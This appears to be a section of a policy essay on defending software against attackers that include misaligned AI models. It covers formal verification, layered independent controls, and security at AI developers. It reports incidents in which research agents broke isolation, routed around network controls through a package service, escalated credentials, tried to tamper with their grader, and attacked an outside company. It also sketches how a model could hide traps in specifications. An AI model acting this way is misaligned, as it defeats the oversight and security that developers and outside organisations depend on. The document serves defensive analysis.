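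### Could a superintelligence fool the checker?

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Thane Ruthenis warned that even mathematically verifiable tools could contain hidden traps. Ruthenis argued that a superintelligent AI would design such tools to exploit bugs in the proof checker, or bugs in human minds that would lead people to misunderstand what the tools do.

The worry about checkers is reasonable. Keles writes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether an AI exploited an error in the checker. But a checker is small enough for people to study closely, and they can run the same proof through several checkers written by different teams. According to Lean (2026), disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that none would catch alone. A deceptive proof would then have to exploit an error in every checker. People can also use a checker that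 the AI didn't supply. The Lean project began in 2013, long before any model could have planted a trap in it, but that helps only as long as people don't let a suspect model rewrite the checker.

A model might find it easier to attack the computer that runs the checker. During OpenAI's tests, agents tried to insert code into the system they thought would grade them. Defenders should therefore run the checker on a machine the model can't reach and have the model submit only the text of its proof.

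Human misunderstanding is harder to rule out. Keles stresses that people verify only particular properties of software, never the software as a whole. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but Andrews and Zhang's project illustrates their point. One Python function counts the numbers in a range, such as every third number from 1 to 100. All the proofs about it assume that the step between numbers isn't zero. If another part of Python passed it a zero, the proofs would still be valid but wouldn't cover that case. A misaligned model that wrote the specification could hide a far more harmful assumption among thousands of sensible ones.

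A program proved correct can still have flaws that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a common tool for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean (kirancodes). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) reports a later test that used Claude to run the program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs beyond what the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

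People can reduce the room for misunderstanding by writing the specification before the model starts, or by taking it from something that already exists. Anthropic took specifications from fuzz tests and, for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, from the public standard for the format. Testing can also show whether a formal model matches the software it represents. Andrews and Zhang compared each copied function with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. They also had a second AI agent review each function, but this review would be less likely to catch deliberate deception if both agents ran on the same model.

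A superintelligence might still find a way through. Ruthenis may be right about an AI so far beyond people that they can't understand even a short specification. The objection is much weaker for the models that exist in late 2026. Such a model has to hide its trap in a small specification that people wrote or approved, or find an error that several independent checkers share, whereas in ordinary software it could hide one anywhere in millions of lines.

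### Independent layers against cooperating agents

Most organizations will have to protect software that nobody has verified. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that organizations should never assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent, overlapping controls for each security goal, which between them keep intruders out, detect them and limit the damage.

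This advice is old, but cooperating agents make it more important. Suppose that 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, face either one control or three independent ones. If the agents don't share what they learn, one of them has to beat all three controls alone. If they do share, a different agent can find the way past each control. The table shows the group's chance of success.

| One agent's chance of beating a given control | One control | Three controls, no sharing | Three controls, sharing |
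|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.07% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.00007% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 7% | Almost zero | 0.03% |

A single control that stops 99% of lone intruders will almost certainly fail against the group. Adding two more controls of the same quality hardly helps if the agents share what they find. If the controls are a hundred times harder to beat, adding two more reduces the group's chance of getting through from 7% to 0.03%. Layers still work against cooperating agents, but each layer must be able to stop the whole group most of the time.

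The calculation also assumes that the controls share no weakness. If one flaw opens all three, the group's chance rises back to the figure for a single control. Something close to this happened at OpenAI. On July 9 an agent broke out of its isolated environment and tried to reach the internet, but a separate network control stopped it. The agent then got around that control, which was working as intended, by using the internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet on the agents' behalf.

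Least privilege, which means giving each program or account only the access it needs, limits what an intruder gains from one success. In June, many of OpenAI's research tasks shared a login for the package service, and agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks and blocked the route the agents had used. The agents found another route within days, so fixing one weakness at a time was too slow to stop them.

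OpenAI has since redesigned its research systems to assume that an intruder may already control a machine or a whole cluster. High-risk model code must run in its own virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also recommends that organizations have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously, because security gaps appear whenever people change something. A model from a different developer would be a better choice for at least some of that testing.

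### Security inside AI companies

Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's network or decide which safeguards OpenAI's models ran with. Outsiders' first line of defense against an unreleased model is the developer's security, which they have no say in.

The same security also protects outsiders from a state that wants to steal the model. After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, moved the copies of the model into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. A copy secured this way is harder for either a thief or an escaping model to take. Keeping track of the copies was difficult. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that every task using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

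In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a suspicious alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Monitoring can miss problems, so developers also need controls that don't depend on anyone noticing them.

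### The measures compared

| Measure | Criminal with a public model | State with a stolen model | Misaligned unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and account bans | Help until he switches to an open-weight model | Almost useless, because the state can remove them | Help only if the developer leaves them on |
| AI-written patches | Work once owners install them | Help less, because a stronger model may find flaws that the defender's model missed | Help less, especially if a related model writes them |
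| Formal verification | Works for the properties proved | Works for the properties proved, because greater skill can't make a sound proof false | Works if people approve the specification and keep the checker out of the model's reach |
| Layered, independent controls | Work well, because few criminals will keep trying to beat several | Help if each control can withstand many cooperating agents | Help on the same condition, both at the developer and at the victim |
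| Isolation and least privilege | Limit what a stolen password opens | Limit how far a break-in spreads | Can keep the model inside, unless it finds a flaw in the isolation itself |
| Security at AI companies | Does little, because anyone can already use the model | Can prevent the theft, but does nothing after it | Can prevent the attack, until a copy runs elsewhere |

Formal verification, independent controls, and isolation with least privilege help against all three attackers, because none of them depends on knowing who the attacker is. Safeguards depend most on knowing this, because they work only on a model that someone other than the attacker controls.

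### Where the two threats call for different policies

Against criminals, an AI company mainly supplies defenses. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. By Anthropic's first update, reviewers had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real.

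If the attacker is a misaligned model, the attack could also come from inside the same company, and this work can add to the danger. The other 4,450 serious reports were still waiting for a careful review. If the maintainers of those projects hadn't yet fixed the flaws, the list gave a supply of attacker-only flaws to anyone who could get hold of it, including a model on the company's own network. A developer should guard such a list about as carefully as it guards the model.

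The two threats also call for spending in different places. A government worried mainly about criminals would want better filters and stricter checks on customers. If its main worry were misaligned models, it would put more into the systems where developers train and test them, and its rules would have to apply before release, because better filters on the public version do nothing to contain a model during testing.

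Defending against human misusers conflicts most sharply with defending against a misaligned model over what to tell outsiders about an unreleased model. Secrecy makes sense against criminals, who could use early news of a flaw or a new method of attack. But if the model may attack before release, outside defenders need help before release. They get early access only after the developer has started using the model itself, so the developer has to start helping them before it shares the model. It can, for instance, search widely used software for flaws, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

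Proofs are especially suitable for this kind of help. A hospital's software supplier can run the proof checker itself, without trusting the developer or the model, and a proof that some code has no memory errors is of little use to a criminal. A list of the programs that the model couldn't prove safe is riskier to share, since an attacker might use it to choose where to look for flaws.

Every AI developer should also have a contact for companies that suspect one of its models of attacking them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before anyone connected it to OpenAI. With such a contact, the next victim could ask on the first day whether a developer's model was involved.
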